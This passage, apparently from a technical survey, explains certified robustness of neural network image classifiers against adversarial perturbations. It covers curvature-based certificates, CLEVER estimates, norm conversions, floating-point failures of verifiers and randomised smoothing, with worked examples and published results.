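By weak duality, d(η) is at most half the squared distance, so √(2d(η)) is a certified lower bound on the distance whenever d(η) is positive. The hard part is the minimisation over x, because the bound is guaranteed only if the solver finds the global minimum.

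Suppose that at every x the eigenvalues of the Hessian of f lie between m and M, with m < 0 < M. The inner objective has the Hessian I + η∇²f(x), whose eigenvalues all lie between 1 + ηm and 1 + ηM. None of them is negative if

−1/M ≤ η ≤ −1/m,

so in this range the inner problem is convex and gradient descent can find its global minimum. For a correctly classified input only the upper limit matters. Since x = x0 gives the inner objective the value ηf(x0), d(η) is negative for every negative η. The largest useful multiplier is therefore 1/|m|, and |m| limits how sharply the margin can bend downwards.

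Take f(x) = 2 − 2x1 − 2x2² at the origin. Its Hessian has eigenvalues 0 and −4, so m = −4 and η can be at most 1/4. The inner objective is

½x1² − 2ηx1 + (½ − 2η)x2² + 2η.

For η up to 1/4, the Lagrangian has a minimum at (2η, 0), and d(η) = 2η − 2η². This increases with η over this range, so the best bound is d(1/4) = 3/8 and the certificate is √(3/4) ≈ 0.87. The decision boundary is the parabola x1 = 1 − x2², and its nearest points to the origin, (½, ±0.71), are also √(3/4) away, so the bound is exact even though the distance problem is not convex.

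A looser curvature bound weakens the certificate. With m = −8, which is still a valid lower bound on the eigenvalues, η can be at most 1/8 and the certificate falls to 0.66.

### A test for exactness

If the minimiser at the best multiplier has margin zero, the certificate is the exact distance. The term ηf(x) vanishes, so d(η) equals half the squared distance to the minimiser. The minimiser is also on the boundary, so the true distance cannot be larger, and the minimiser is a closest boundary point. Checking that the margin is zero takes one evaluation of the network.

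We can work out which inputs pass. At a nearest boundary point x*, the step x* − x0 is perpendicular to the boundary, so it equals −η∇f(x*) with η = ‖x* − x0‖/‖∇f(x*)‖. If this η is below 1/|m|, the inner problem is convex and x* is its minimiser. So the method is exact for every input with

distance to the boundary < ‖∇f(x*)‖ / |m|.

Multiplying the margin by a constant does not affect the test or the certificate, because the gradient and the curvature scale together. In the example, the nearest boundary point to (0.6, 0) is (1, 0), where the gradient has length 2. With m = −4, the limit is 0.5, which is more than the distance of 0.4, so the test passes. With m = −8, the limit is only 0.25, so the test fails and the certificate is 0.37.

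The origin is exactly at the limit. At η = 1/4 the coefficient of x2² is zero, so every point on the line x1 = ½ minimises the inner objective, including the two nearest boundary points. A solver that starts at the origin does not move in the x2 direction, so it returns (½, 0), where the margin is 1. The test fails for this minimiser although the dual value is exact.

### Which number to report

Singla and Feizi define their curvature-based robustness certificate (CRC) as the distance from x0 to the minimiser, not as √(2d), where d is the dual value. At the origin in the example, CRC is 0.5 and √(2d) is 0.87.

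Both numbers are valid. The slope of d at η is the margin at the minimiser, so the search raises η as long as that margin is positive. It stops where the margin is zero or where η reaches 1/|m|. In

d(η) = ½‖x − x0‖² + ηf(x)

the last term is therefore zero or positive at the best multiplier, and the distance to the minimiser cannot exceed √(2d). If the margin is positive there, CRC throws away the term ηf(x). The two numbers agree when the test passes.

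The loss is largest when the curvature bound is poor. For small η, the minimiser is only about η‖∇f(x0)‖ from x0, whereas √(2d) is about √(2ηf(x0)). If the example had a curvature bound of m = −100, CRC would give 0.02 and the dual value would give 0.20.

The algorithm in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* searches for η by bisection, with at most 30 updates of η and 20 gradient steps for each. It may therefore stop before reaching the inner minimum, and the dual value it computes may then be too high to be a valid lower bound. Because the inner objective has curvature of at least 1 + ηm, its value can still fall by at most the squared length of its gradient divided by 2(1 + ηm). Subtracting this amount gives a valid bound, provided that η stays slightly below 1/|m|.

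The same curvature limit also applies when the radius is fixed. For a ball of radius ρ, the dual minimises f(x) + (η/2)(‖x − x0‖² − ρ²) over x, and this function is convex when η ≥ |m|. If the minimiser lies exactly ρ away from x0, it has the smallest margin in the ball. In the example with ρ = 0.5, η = 4 gives the minimiser (0.5, 0), so the smallest margin in the ball is exactly 1.

### Curvature bounds from the weights

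For a network with one hidden layer, the margin is a constant plus the sum of a_i σ(w_i·x + b_i) over the units, where σ is the activation function. Its Hessian is

Σ a_i σ″(z_i) w_i w_iᵀ,

where z_i is the input to unit i. Only the second derivative σ″ depends on x, and it has known limits:

| Activation | Largest slope | Range of σ″ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| softplus | 1 | 0 to 0.25 |
| sigmoid | 0.25 | −0.096 to 0.096 |
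| tanh | 1 | −0.77 to 0.77 |

Replacing each a_i σ″(z_i) with its smallest possible value gives a fixed matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is m. Using the largest possible values instead gives a matrix whose largest eigenvalue is M. Power iteration finds both eigenvalues quickly.

The bound treats the units as independent, so it can be loose. For example, two softplus units with the same incoming weights w and bias but output weights 1 and −1 cancel exactly and add no curvature to the margin. The bound still includes −0.25‖w‖² for the second unit.

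The example network has kinks, so its curvature has no finite bound. Replace each ReLU in it by log(1 + e^(βz))/β, which approaches the ReLU as the sharpness β grows. Its second derivative is at most β/4, so m = −β/2 and η can be at most 2/β. At the origin, the dual value gives:

| Sharpness β | True ℓ2 distance | Certificate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
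| 100 | 1.00 | 0.28 |

For large β the certificate is close to √(8/β), which tends to zero. The curvature bound is tight, since the Hessian at the origin has the eigenvalue −β/2. The certificate shrinks because the method uses a single limit for the whole input space, so one sharp bend anywhere restricts η everywhere.

In deeper networks, the Hessian is a sum of one term per hidden layer. The term for layer k contains the second derivatives in that layer, the sensitivity of the margin to the layer's outputs, and the sensitivity of those outputs to the network's input, which enters twice. Singla and Feizi bound the sensitivity to the input by the product of the largest slopes and the spectral norms of the first k weight matrices. They bound the sensitivity of the margin by multiplying the absolute values of the later weights. Summing the resulting bounds over the layers gives a number K that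 no eigenvalue exceeds in absolute value, so m = −K and M = K.

Each of these steps becomes looser as the network gets deeper. With tanh units and spectral norms of 2, the squared product of the norms is 4 for the first hidden layer, 16 for the second and 64 for the third. Taking absolute values also removes any cancellation between positive and negative weights. Singla and Feizi compared K with the largest Hessian eigenvalue they found on test images, a lower bound on the true maximum curvature. The gap between the two values grew with depth but shrank sharply when they trained the network with a penalty on K.

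Averaging a classifier's 0-or-1 answer over Gaussian noise of standard deviation s also limits curvature. The Hessian eigenvalues of the averaged function provably lie between −1/s² and 1/s², whatever the underlying network.

### How often the distance is exact

In *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Singla and Feizi ran the test on MNIST networks with hidden layers of 1,024 sigmoid units. They count the output layer, so their 2-, 3- and 4-layer networks have one, two and three hidden layers. The last two columns show the shares of inputs for which the method found, respectively, a provably worst perturbation within ℓ2 radius 0.5 and a provably closest boundary point.

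| Layers | Curvature penalty | Accuracy | Worst perturbation | Closest point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | none | 98.77% | 5.05% | 2.24% |
| 2 | 0.03 | 98.30% | 100% | 44.17% |
| 3 | none | 98.52% | 0% | 0.12% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 97.60% | 100% | 22.59% |
| 4 | none | 98.22% | 0% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 0.07 | 95.24% | 100% | 19.53% |

Without the penalty, 0.01% is about one of the 10,000 test images. The worst perturbation is easier to find than the closest point because, on the penalised networks, a radius of 0.5 is short compared with the typical distance to the boundary, and the limit on η matters less over short distances.

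Singla and Feizi argue from these results that smooth activations may be critical for strong robustness guarantees, since even checking a worst-case perturbation is intractable for ReLU networks. The table supports the narrower claim that the method needs low curvature, which requires smoothness but is not ensured by it. The method could almost never compute the distances for smooth networks trained in the ordinary way, and a sharp enough softplus approximates a ReLU as closely as one likes.

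By default they measure the margin against the runner-up, the wrong class with the highest score, but the nearest boundary may belong to another class. If the runner-up has margin 1 and gradient length 1, its boundary is about 1 away, while a class with margin 1.5 and gradient length 3 has a boundary only about 0.5 away. A "provably closest" point is therefore closest only among points on the boundary with the runner-up. Its distance is an upper bound on the minimum adversarial distance, but it certifies the prediction only after the other eight wrong digits have also been checked.

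### Comparison with CROWN

Singla and Feizi also compared CRC with CROWN on sigmoid networks, again for the runner-up class, using 150 randomly chosen images that the network classified correctly. These are the mean certified ℓ2 distances:

| Layers | Training | CROWN | CRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | ordinary | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| 2 | curvature penalty | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| 2 | penalty and adversarial examples | 0.43 | 1.55 |
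| 3 | ordinary | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 3 | curvature penalty | 0.40 | 1.08 |
| 4 | ordinary | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| 4 | curvature penalty | 0.41 | 1.05 |
| 4 | penalty and adversarial examples | 0.40 | 1.06 |

The table omits the 3-layer network trained with both the penalty and adversarial examples. Its published values, 0.39799 for CROWN and 1.07842 for CRC, are identical to those for the network trained with the penalty alone. The two networks have different accuracies (97.23% and 97.71%), so this is almost certainly a copying error, and the paper does not show which network the values belong to.

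CRC certifies more than CROWN on the 2-layer network with ordinary training and on every network with a curvature penalty, where the factor is about 2.5 or more. It certifies far less than CROWN on the deeper networks with ordinary training. That gap is partly due to reporting the distance to the minimiser, because with a very small η the dual value would be many times larger, though it might still fall short of CROWN. The means also depend somewhat on the sample, and another table in the paper gives 0.50 for the 2-layer network with ordinary training.

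Singla and Feizi use local curvature bounds to improve the certificate. They first compute a certificate R with the global bound, then bound σ″ only over inputs within R of x0, compute a new certificate with the smaller curvature, and repeat this five times. On 2-layer networks, this raised the mean certificate by 17%, from 0.50 to 0.58, for networks trained in the ordinary way, and by about 2% or less for those trained with a curvature penalty. The gain was insignificant for deeper networks.

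This procedure, as their appendix describes it, seems to have a gap. A curvature bound that holds only within R of the input does not limit how fast the margin falls beyond R, so it cannot by itself extend the certificate beyond R. The remedy is to fix a larger radius first and cap the certificate at it, as Kuvshinov and Günnemann do for their pre-activation bounds.

### A formula in place of the solver

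Entesari and colleagues avoid the optimisation over x. Let L be a limit on how fast the gradient can change, ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖, and let g be the length of the gradient at x0. A step of length r then leaves a margin of at least f(x0) − gr − ½Lr². This parabola reaches zero at

r = (−g + √(g² + 2L f(x0))) / L,

which is a certificate. The formula also holds for other norms, with the dual norm for the gradients.

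In the parabola example, f(x0) = 2 and g = 2 at the origin, where the true distance is 0.87:

| Certificate at the origin | Curvature bound 4 | Curvature bound 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| distance to the minimiser (CRC) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| formula | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| dual value | 0.87 | 0.66 |

With the same curvature bound, the dual value is at least as large as the formula's value. This is because replacing f by the parabola can only lower the inner minimum, and the distance problem for the parabola has no duality gap, by the S-procedure. The formula can still give a larger lower bound than CRC as published, as it does here, and it takes a single gradient evaluation.

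The formula gives a certificate at least as large as the Lipschitz certificate f(x0)/C if L ≤ 2C(C − g)/f(x0), where C is a Lipschitz constant and g is the gradient norm at x0. For example, with a margin f(x0) = 2, g = 1 and C = 4, this holds for any L up to 12. If g = C, knowing the curvature cannot improve on the Lipschitz certificate.

The reverse of this argument gives an attack certificate, a radius within which an adversarial example must exist. The margin after a step of length r along the negative gradient is at most f(x0) − gr + ½Lr². If this bound is zero or less for some r, an adversarial example exists within distance r of x0. At (0.9, 0) in the parabola example, with L = 4, the two formulas place the distance between 0.092 and 0.113, and the true distance is 0.1. Attack certificates exist only close to the boundary. Along the x1 axis in this example, they start at x1 = 0.75.

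On a CIFAR-10 network, Entesari and colleagues obtained attack certificates for 808 of the 10,000 test images, 645 of them with a radius of at most 36/255. The network classifies 56.19% of the images correctly, and subtracting these 645 leaves at most 49.74% that can be robust at that radius. They conclude that the true share lies between this limit and the 47.16% that are proven robust. Their own PGD attack gives a tighter upper limit of 48.46%, so the attack certificates save the work of attacking those 645 images but do not narrow the range.

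### Curvature layer by layer

Their main contribution is a better way to bound L. For a function h(x) = u(v(x)), the chain rule writes the derivative of h as a product of two factors, and each factor can change as x moves. Counting both changes gives, in the ℓ2 norm,

L(h) ≤ L(v)·C(u) + L(u)·C(v)²,

where C is the Lipschitz constant of a function and L that of its derivative. Starting from the input, the algorithm applies this rule one layer at a time, so it needs only the constants of single layers and of the network up to each layer.

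To get the Lipschitz constants without multiplying norms, Entesari and colleagues write tanh(z) as z/2 plus a remainder whose slope lies between −½ and ½. The linear parts of successive layers combine into matrix products, so weights can cancel before norms are taken. Norms enter only for the remainders, which have half the Lipschitz constant of tanh. If every layer is built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the curvature bound for the whole network is the sum of the bounds for the layers.

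The rule covers networks with several outputs, residual connections and convolutions. It requires the gradient to change at a limited rate but doesn't require a second derivative, so it also covers the exponential linear unit, whose second derivative jumps at zero. Entesari and colleagues tested both curvature bounds in Singla and Feizi's certificate algorithm on a 6-layer MNIST network trained with a curvature penalty. Their own bound gave larger certified radii.

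They also shrink the constants by fixing one of the two points at the input x0. For example, tanh has a global Lipschitz constant of 1, but it changes by less than 0.582 per unit of distance from the point 2. On MNIST networks of various depths, the average of these anchored bounds over the test images was well below the global bounds. The formula can use an anchored L because it compares gradients only with the gradient at x0, but the dual problem can't because its convexity depends on the curvature everywhere.

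### A curved last stage on a 1-Lipschitz network

If curvature bounds are tight only for shallow networks, they can be applied to just the last stage of a deep one. Singla and Feizi (2022), in *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness*, start from a 1-Lipschitz convolutional network, in which no layer can increase the ℓ2 distance between two inputs. They replace its final linear layer with a small network that has one hidden layer of softplus units, and compute CRC for this small network alone.

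The certificate also holds for the full network. A change of length r to the image moves the small network's input by at most r, so if no change shorter than R alters the small network's classification, no change shorter than R to the image does either. Even an exact distance for the small network gives only a lower bound on the distance for the image, because the earlier layers may shrink the change, or no image may map to the nearest boundary point.

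On CIFAR-10 this raised certified accuracy at radius 36/255 from 62.75% to 66.99% for a network with 16 convolutional layers, and from 55.74% to 65.51% for one with 41. These gains also include the effect of a new pooling layer added at the same time. The small network's certificates were often very small with ordinary training, so Singla and Feizi trained it on perturbed inputs with a curvature penalty.

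They were stricter about numerical error than in 2020. They counted an image as certified only if the gradient of the inner objective was at most 10^−6 when the solver stopped. They also divided each certificate by a numerical estimate of the network's Lipschitz constant, since their layers are only approximately 1-Lipschitz. For CIFAR-100 they checked only the ten classes with the highest scores, because solving a problem for all 99 wrong classes took too long. The other 90 classes are unlikely to be nearer, but the published certificates don't prove it.

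### Convex margins

If the margin f is convex, then m = 0 and the limit on η disappears. The inputs with f(x) ≤ 0 then form a convex set, and finding the distance to that set is a convex problem. There is therefore no gap, and the activations need not be smooth.

The example network has this property in one direction only. Its margin at the origin is 2 minus two convex functions, so it bends the wrong way. For an input that the network assigns to the rival class, the relevant margin is

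max(0, x1+x2) + max(0, x1−x2) − 2,

which is convex. Take the input (3, 2.5), where this margin is 4. The nearest boundary point is (1, 1), at an ℓ2 distance of 2.5, and a quadratic programme finds it exactly. The programme needs only the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z for each unit, together with y1 + y2 ≤ 2. Outputs larger than the true ReLU values would only make the last constraint harder to satisfy, so the relaxation loses nothing.

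A lower bound on the distance does not require solving the quadratic programme. A convex function never falls below its tangent plane, so the formula for linear margins, which divides the margin by the dual norm of its gradient, still gives a valid lower bound. At (3, 2.5) the margin is 4 and the gradient is (2, 0), so the bound is 4/2 = 2.

In 2023, Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, built classifiers around this property. A ReLU network is convex in its input if all weights after the first layer are non-negative, apart from direct connections from the input, which can have either sign. A purely convex margin forces the region of the other class to be convex, which is restrictive. They therefore put a simple feature map in front, such as φ(x) = (x − μ, |x − μ|), where μ is the mean of the data. The certificate becomes

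margin / (Lipschitz constant of φ × dual norm of the gradient with respect to the features).

For this map, the Lipschitz constant is at most 2 in the ℓ1 norm, √2 in ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ∞. One gradient evaluation gives certificates for all three norms. With the feature map, the margin is no longer convex in x, so the distance problem is not convex either, and the certificate is only a lower bound.

The guarantee covers one class. An input of the other class lies in a convex region, and finding the nearest point on its boundary is a non-convex problem, as it is at the origin of the example network. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that in many applications only one direction of attack matters. A spammer, for example, wants the filter to let spam through and has no interest in making ordinary mail look like spam. Shifting the classification threshold to favour the protected class enlarges its certificates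 but misclassifies more inputs of the other class. In the extreme, the classifier always predicts the protected class, with an infinite certified radius.

They tested such classifiers on pairs of image classes, such as the digits 3 and 8 or cats and dogs, and on malware detection, and report radii competitive with those of the best existing methods with much less computation. They also show that a convex classifier can perfectly separate the cats from the dogs in the CIFAR-10 training set even without a feature map, so convexity limits the ability to fit data less than it might seem. Extending the approach to many classes requires combining several such classifiers, which they demonstrate only as a proof of concept on malware families.

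## What a certified distance does and does not measure

The programmes described so far return lower bounds on the minimum adversarial distance. Papers also report upper bounds from attacks and estimates as "robustness", but the three kinds of number support different conclusions. Even a tight certificate holds only for a particular norm and for exact arithmetic, and averaging certificates over a test set can rank a worse classifier above a better one.

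### Certificates, attack bounds and estimates

In the example network, the triangle relaxation proves that no ℓ∞ change smaller than 2/3 alters the answer at the origin. If an attack finds the adversarial example (1.2, 0.3), which is 1.2 away, then the minimum adversarial distance lies between 2/3 and 1.2. Its true value is 1. A better relaxation can only raise the lower bound, and a better attack can only reduce the upper bound. An estimate may be closer to the true distance than either bound, but it can be too high or too low, so it cannot rule out any value of the distance.

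A well-known estimate is the CLEVER score from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. It starts from the Lipschitz certificate described earlier, which divides the margin by the largest dual norm of the gradient in a ball of radius R. CLEVER does not bound that largest value. It estimates it from random points, in four steps:

- Draw batches of random points from the ball and compute the dual norm of the margin's gradient at each.
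- Keep the largest value from each batch.
- Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these values. Extreme value theory suggests this family for the maximum of many samples when the values have an upper limit, and the distribution's upper end point is the estimate of that limit.
- Divide the margin by the end point, and report R instead if the quotient is larger than R.

In the example network, almost any batch would include the steepest gradient, which has ℓ1 norm 2, so with R = 1 the ℓ∞ score at the origin is 2/2 = 1. This equals the true distance, but sampling does not rule out a steeper region of the margin between the sampled points.

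Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, put a staircase function in front of an ordinary network. The function rounds every input value up to a multiple of 1/255, so an image with 8-bit pixel values passes through unchanged, and any adversarial image of this kind still fools the network. But the staircase is flat except at its jumps, so every sampled gradient is almost certainly zero and CLEVER returns R, the largest score it can give.

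CLEVER's theory requires a Lipschitz continuous function, and a staircase function is not Lipschitz continuous. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with steep ramps, which make the function continuous but are just as hard to find by sampling. If each ramp takes up a billionth of a step, there is less than a 2% chance that any pixel value in 20,000 random images of 784 pixels falls on a ramp. He also pointed out that CLEVER estimates a bound without proving it, and that it does not detect when rounding in a computer flattens gradients by accident, as can happen when a sigmoid unit saturates.

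Hidden gradients also mislead attacks, which follow gradients to find adversarial examples. This effect is called gradient masking, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven of the defences presented at the ICLR 2018 conference relied on it.

CLEVER's authors replied the same year. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, argue that the score is a tool for a network's designers, who know that the staircase is there. The designers can apply the staircase on the forward pass and treat it as the identity when they compute gradients. Weng and colleagues tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two masking transformations, using 100 randomly chosen images and skipping the misclassified ones. These are the mean ℓ2 scores, with the mean distance found by the Carlini–Wagner attack:

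| Rival class | No transformation | 3-bit colour | JPEG compression | Attack distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 | 0.206 |
| random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 | 0.528 |
| least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 | 0.661 |

The transformations did not inflate the scores, so the reply deals with the staircase when the user knows about it, but not when the user is unaware that something hides the gradients. Scores below the attack distance are also weak evidence that the scores do not exceed the true distance, because a score can lie between the two distances.

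Weng and colleagues also introduced a second-order score. They estimate the largest curvature in the ball by sampling and put the estimate into the same parabola formula that Entesari and colleagues later used with proven bounds. On a CIFAR-10 network with tanh units, the mean first- and second-order scores were similar. On individual images, the larger score exceeded the smaller by 44% to 77% on average, depending on the rival class and on which score was larger. These differences roughly indicate how uncertain a single score is.

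### An estimate with a provable error

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, estimate the ℓ2 distance by walking from the input straight down the gradient of the margin until the margin reaches zero. The length t of this walk is an attack bound, since it ends on the decision boundary. For smooth margins whose gradient does not vanish on the boundary, they prove that the distance d also satisfies

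t/ρ < d ≤ t

for every input in a strip along the boundary, where ρ can be any number between √2 and 2. The strip is narrower for smaller ρ. Inside it, t/ρ is a certificate that takes only a one-dimensional search.

The parabola margin 2 − 2x1 − 2x2² from the previous section shows why the strip matters. The walk from the origin ends at (1, 0), so t = 1, and the true distance is 0.87. The walk from (−3, 0) ends at the same point, so t = 4, but the true distance is 1.94. Dividing this t by ρ = 2 gives 2, which exceeds the true distance and so is not a valid certificate.

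The width of the strip depends on the gradient and curvature near the boundary. For ρ ≈ 1.46, Brau and colleagues prove that it is at least about 0.13 times the smallest gradient length divided by the largest curvature. They could not compute these two quantities for real networks, so they estimated the width from 60% of the test images, as the smallest distance at which the inequality failed:

| Dataset | Estimated width for ρ ≈ 1.46 | Mean distance found by a slow attack |
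| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.59 | 1.33 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| traffic signs | 0.58 | 2.62 |

The widths cover only inputs much closer to the boundary than average. Brau and colleagues then ran four attacks limited to a size of t/ρ. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attacks succeeded on one image in each dataset inside the estimated strip, so the estimated widths were too large. The theorem is a guarantee, but a number computed from an estimated width is still an estimate.

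### Summaries over a test set

Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least ε. The mean certified distance averages the radii r_i, with r_i = 0 for a misclassified input. The two are closely related. Each radius can be written as an integral,

r_i = ∫ [r_i ≥ ε] dε, for ε from 0 to infinity,

where the bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Averaging over the inputs turns the bracket into the certified accuracy at ε. The mean certified distance is therefore the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε.

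A curve can have a large area because it is high or because it has a long tail. Suppose classifier A labels every input correctly with a certified radius of 1, and classifier B labels 40% of them correctly with a certified radius of 3 and mislabels the rest.

| Summary | Classifier A | Classifier B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| certified accuracy at 0.5 | 100% | 40% |
| certified accuracy at 2 | 0% | 40% |
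| mean certified distance, errors count as 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| mean over correctly classified inputs only | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The mean favours B, although B gets most inputs wrong. Certified accuracy favours A at radius 0.5 and B at radius 2, so the ranking also depends on the radius. The mean in the last row is worse still, because a network can raise it by misclassifying the inputs near its boundary. Several comparisons in earlier sections use that mean, which is harmless when two methods certify the same network on the same images but can mislead when the networks differ. Publishing the whole certified-accuracy curve avoids choosing a single summary.

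### Converting between norms

The ℓ2 length of a change is at least its ℓ∞ length, which is the size of its largest coordinate, so a certified ℓ∞ radius of ε is also a certified ℓ2 radius of ε. But an ℓ∞ change of size ε to d coordinates can have an ℓ2 length of up to √d·ε, so an ℓ2 radius of r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only r/√d. For an MNIST image, d = 784 and √d = 28, so an ℓ2 radius of 1.58 becomes an ℓ∞ radius of 0.056.

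For larger images the converted radius can be useless. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the common ℓ2 radius of 36/255 converts to an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.65/255. If pixel values are whole multiples of 1/255, the only image within that radius is the original.

A certified distance also depends on the scale of the inputs. Many networks receive pixel values divided by their standard deviation, and dividing by 0.5 doubles every distance. Radii from two papers are comparable only when they are on the same scale.

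### A small certificate, and a large one

A certificate can be small because the network is fragile or because the method is loose. On the MNIST networks of Salman and colleagues, the attack bounds were up to about five times the best certificates from linear relaxations. If network A has a certificate of 0.3 and an attack bound of 0.4, while network B has 0.1 and 0.9, either network could have the larger minimum adversarial distance. A's distance is certain to be larger only if its certificate exceeds B's attack bound.

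A large distance isn't always desirable either. The definition fixes the correct class at the original image, but an image far enough away may belong to another class. A handwritten 3 can turn into an 8, and a network that still classifies it as a 3 is then wrong. If a network correctly classifies two inputs of different classes that lie a distance D apart, their certified radii add up to at most D, because otherwise some point between them would need two labels. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the image with every pixel at 0.5 lies within ℓ∞ distance 0.5 of every image, so no network can certify a radius above 0.5 for both of two correctly classified images from different classes.

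Norm balls also leave out many small changes that matter in practice. These are the sizes of some changes to a 28 × 28 image:

| Change | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| make every pixel brighter by 0.1 | 78.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| turn one black pixel white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| turn a black 3 × 3 patch white | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| move a white vertical stroke, 20 pixels tall, sideways by one pixel | 40 | 6.3 | 1 |

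A change that a person would hardly notice can still fall outside any useful certificate in the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. The linear and mixed-integer programmes allow other linear constraints on the input, so they can cover a range of brightness levels directly, but shifts and rotations have to be described separately.

Norm balls also contain points that are not images because some pixel values are below 0 or above 1. Brau and colleagues note that ignoring these pixel limits can only make the distance smaller. The certificate remains valid, but the nearest real image that fools the network may be farther away.

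### Certificates and real computers

The proofs in earlier sections assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds after almost every operation. In single precision, which most networks use, 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24, so 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0, whereas in double precision it gives 1. The order of operations also matters. Working left to right in single precision, 1 + 1 + 2^24 gives 2^24 + 2, but 2^24 + 1 + 1 gives 2^24.

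Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used this to build networks for which verifiers give wrong results. They started from an MNIST network trained by Wong and Kolter's method and added a unit that computes a sum like those above, so its output depends on the computer's precision or order of summation. When the unit gives one of its two possible results, further units shift all the scores by one class, which makes nearly every answer wrong. One version classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another, sensitive to the order of summation, scored 0.11% on a graphics processor when images were processed one at a time and 98.11% when they were processed in batches of ten.

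They tested eight verifiers on such networks in ten set-ups, using 100 test images and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. A verifier that covered every possible deployment would not have certified any of the images.

| Hidden trigger | Set-ups that noticed it |
| --- | --- |
| precision | 0 of 10 |
| order of summation, easy version | 10 of 10 |
| order of summation, harder version | 4 of 10 |
| order of summation, hardest version | 0 of 10 |

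Several methods, including β-CROWN and that of Tjeng and colleagues, certified 97 of the 100 images for the precision network, the same share as for the original. The hardest summation trigger never fired in the eight environments that Szász and colleagues ran, so that row describes a possible failure that they did not observe. The attacker also has to control the weights and know how the network will run, and the large weights of these triggers are easy to spot.

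Rounding the verifier's own calculations outwards does not solve the problem. Interval arithmetic that adds (1 + 1) + 2^24 gets exactly 2^24 + 2, while a deployed network that adds in another order gets 2^24. Szász and colleagues offer no working defence, but they say one would need the deployment to always perform the same operations in the same order, and the verifier to follow that order, precision and rounding. Forcing hardware to behave this way slows it substantially and takes substantial engineering work, according to *TAO* (2025). Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have known limits, as an alternative.

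Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether rounding errors can invalidate certificates that check whether the margin exceeds Lε, where L is a Lipschitz constant. These certificates are conservative, so they might be expected to absorb such errors. Using a formally verified certifier that computes in exact fractions, Murray found false certificates for single-precision networks at radii between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6. A search around ordinary test images found none at the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3.

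He then tampered with the MNIST network by adding a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in single precision it leaves large rounding errors. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images at radius 0.3. The search found counterexamples for 24 of them. With similar tampering, the search refuted 2.5% of the certificates for Fashion-MNIST and 7.9% for CIFAR-10.

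Murray's check requires the margin to exceed Lε plus a proven allowance for rounding error anywhere in the ball. It rejects every certificate that his counterexamples refuted, takes milliseconds per image and loses little certified accuracy except on CIFAR-10. Measurements in double precision before deployment recover most of the loss on CIFAR-10. The proof assistant Rocq checked the theory, but the Python program that computes the certificates is unverified. The theory also assumes that activation functions introduce no rounding error, so it does not cover tanh or the sigmoid.

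Another option is to verify the program code itself, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) ran general software verifiers on 912 such tasks. In one set-up, the tool CBMC returned 371 correct answers and 121 wrong ones. ESBMC returned 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750.

A wrong proof can easily go unnoticed. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that the true answer to a verification question is usually unknown in advance, so the organisers treat a claimed proof as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

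### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies networks that are too large for the methods above, but the certificate belongs to a different classifier. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to the input many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent answer. If the network gives that answer with probability p of at least 1/2, no ℓ2 change smaller than

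s·Φ⁻¹(p)

alters the smoothed answer, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Cohen and colleagues proved this in 2019.

At the origin of the example network with s = 0.5, about 97.5% of noisy copies keep the correct class, so the smoothed classifier's certified radius is about 0.98. Adding a tiny misclassified region at a distance of 0.001 from the origin hardly changes the probability p or this radius, but it reduces the original network's distance to 0.001. The certificate does not apply to the original network when it is deployed without the noise.

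The guarantee is also probabilistic, because nobody can compute p exactly for a large network. The usual procedure runs the network on 100,000 noisy copies and uses a lower limit on p that is valid with probability at least 99.9%. Each certificate therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of being false, so at most ten false certificates are expected among 10,000 test images. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) explains that papers report an "approximate certified accuracy" for this reason. These certificates have a proven limit on how often they are wrong, which CLEVER scores lack.

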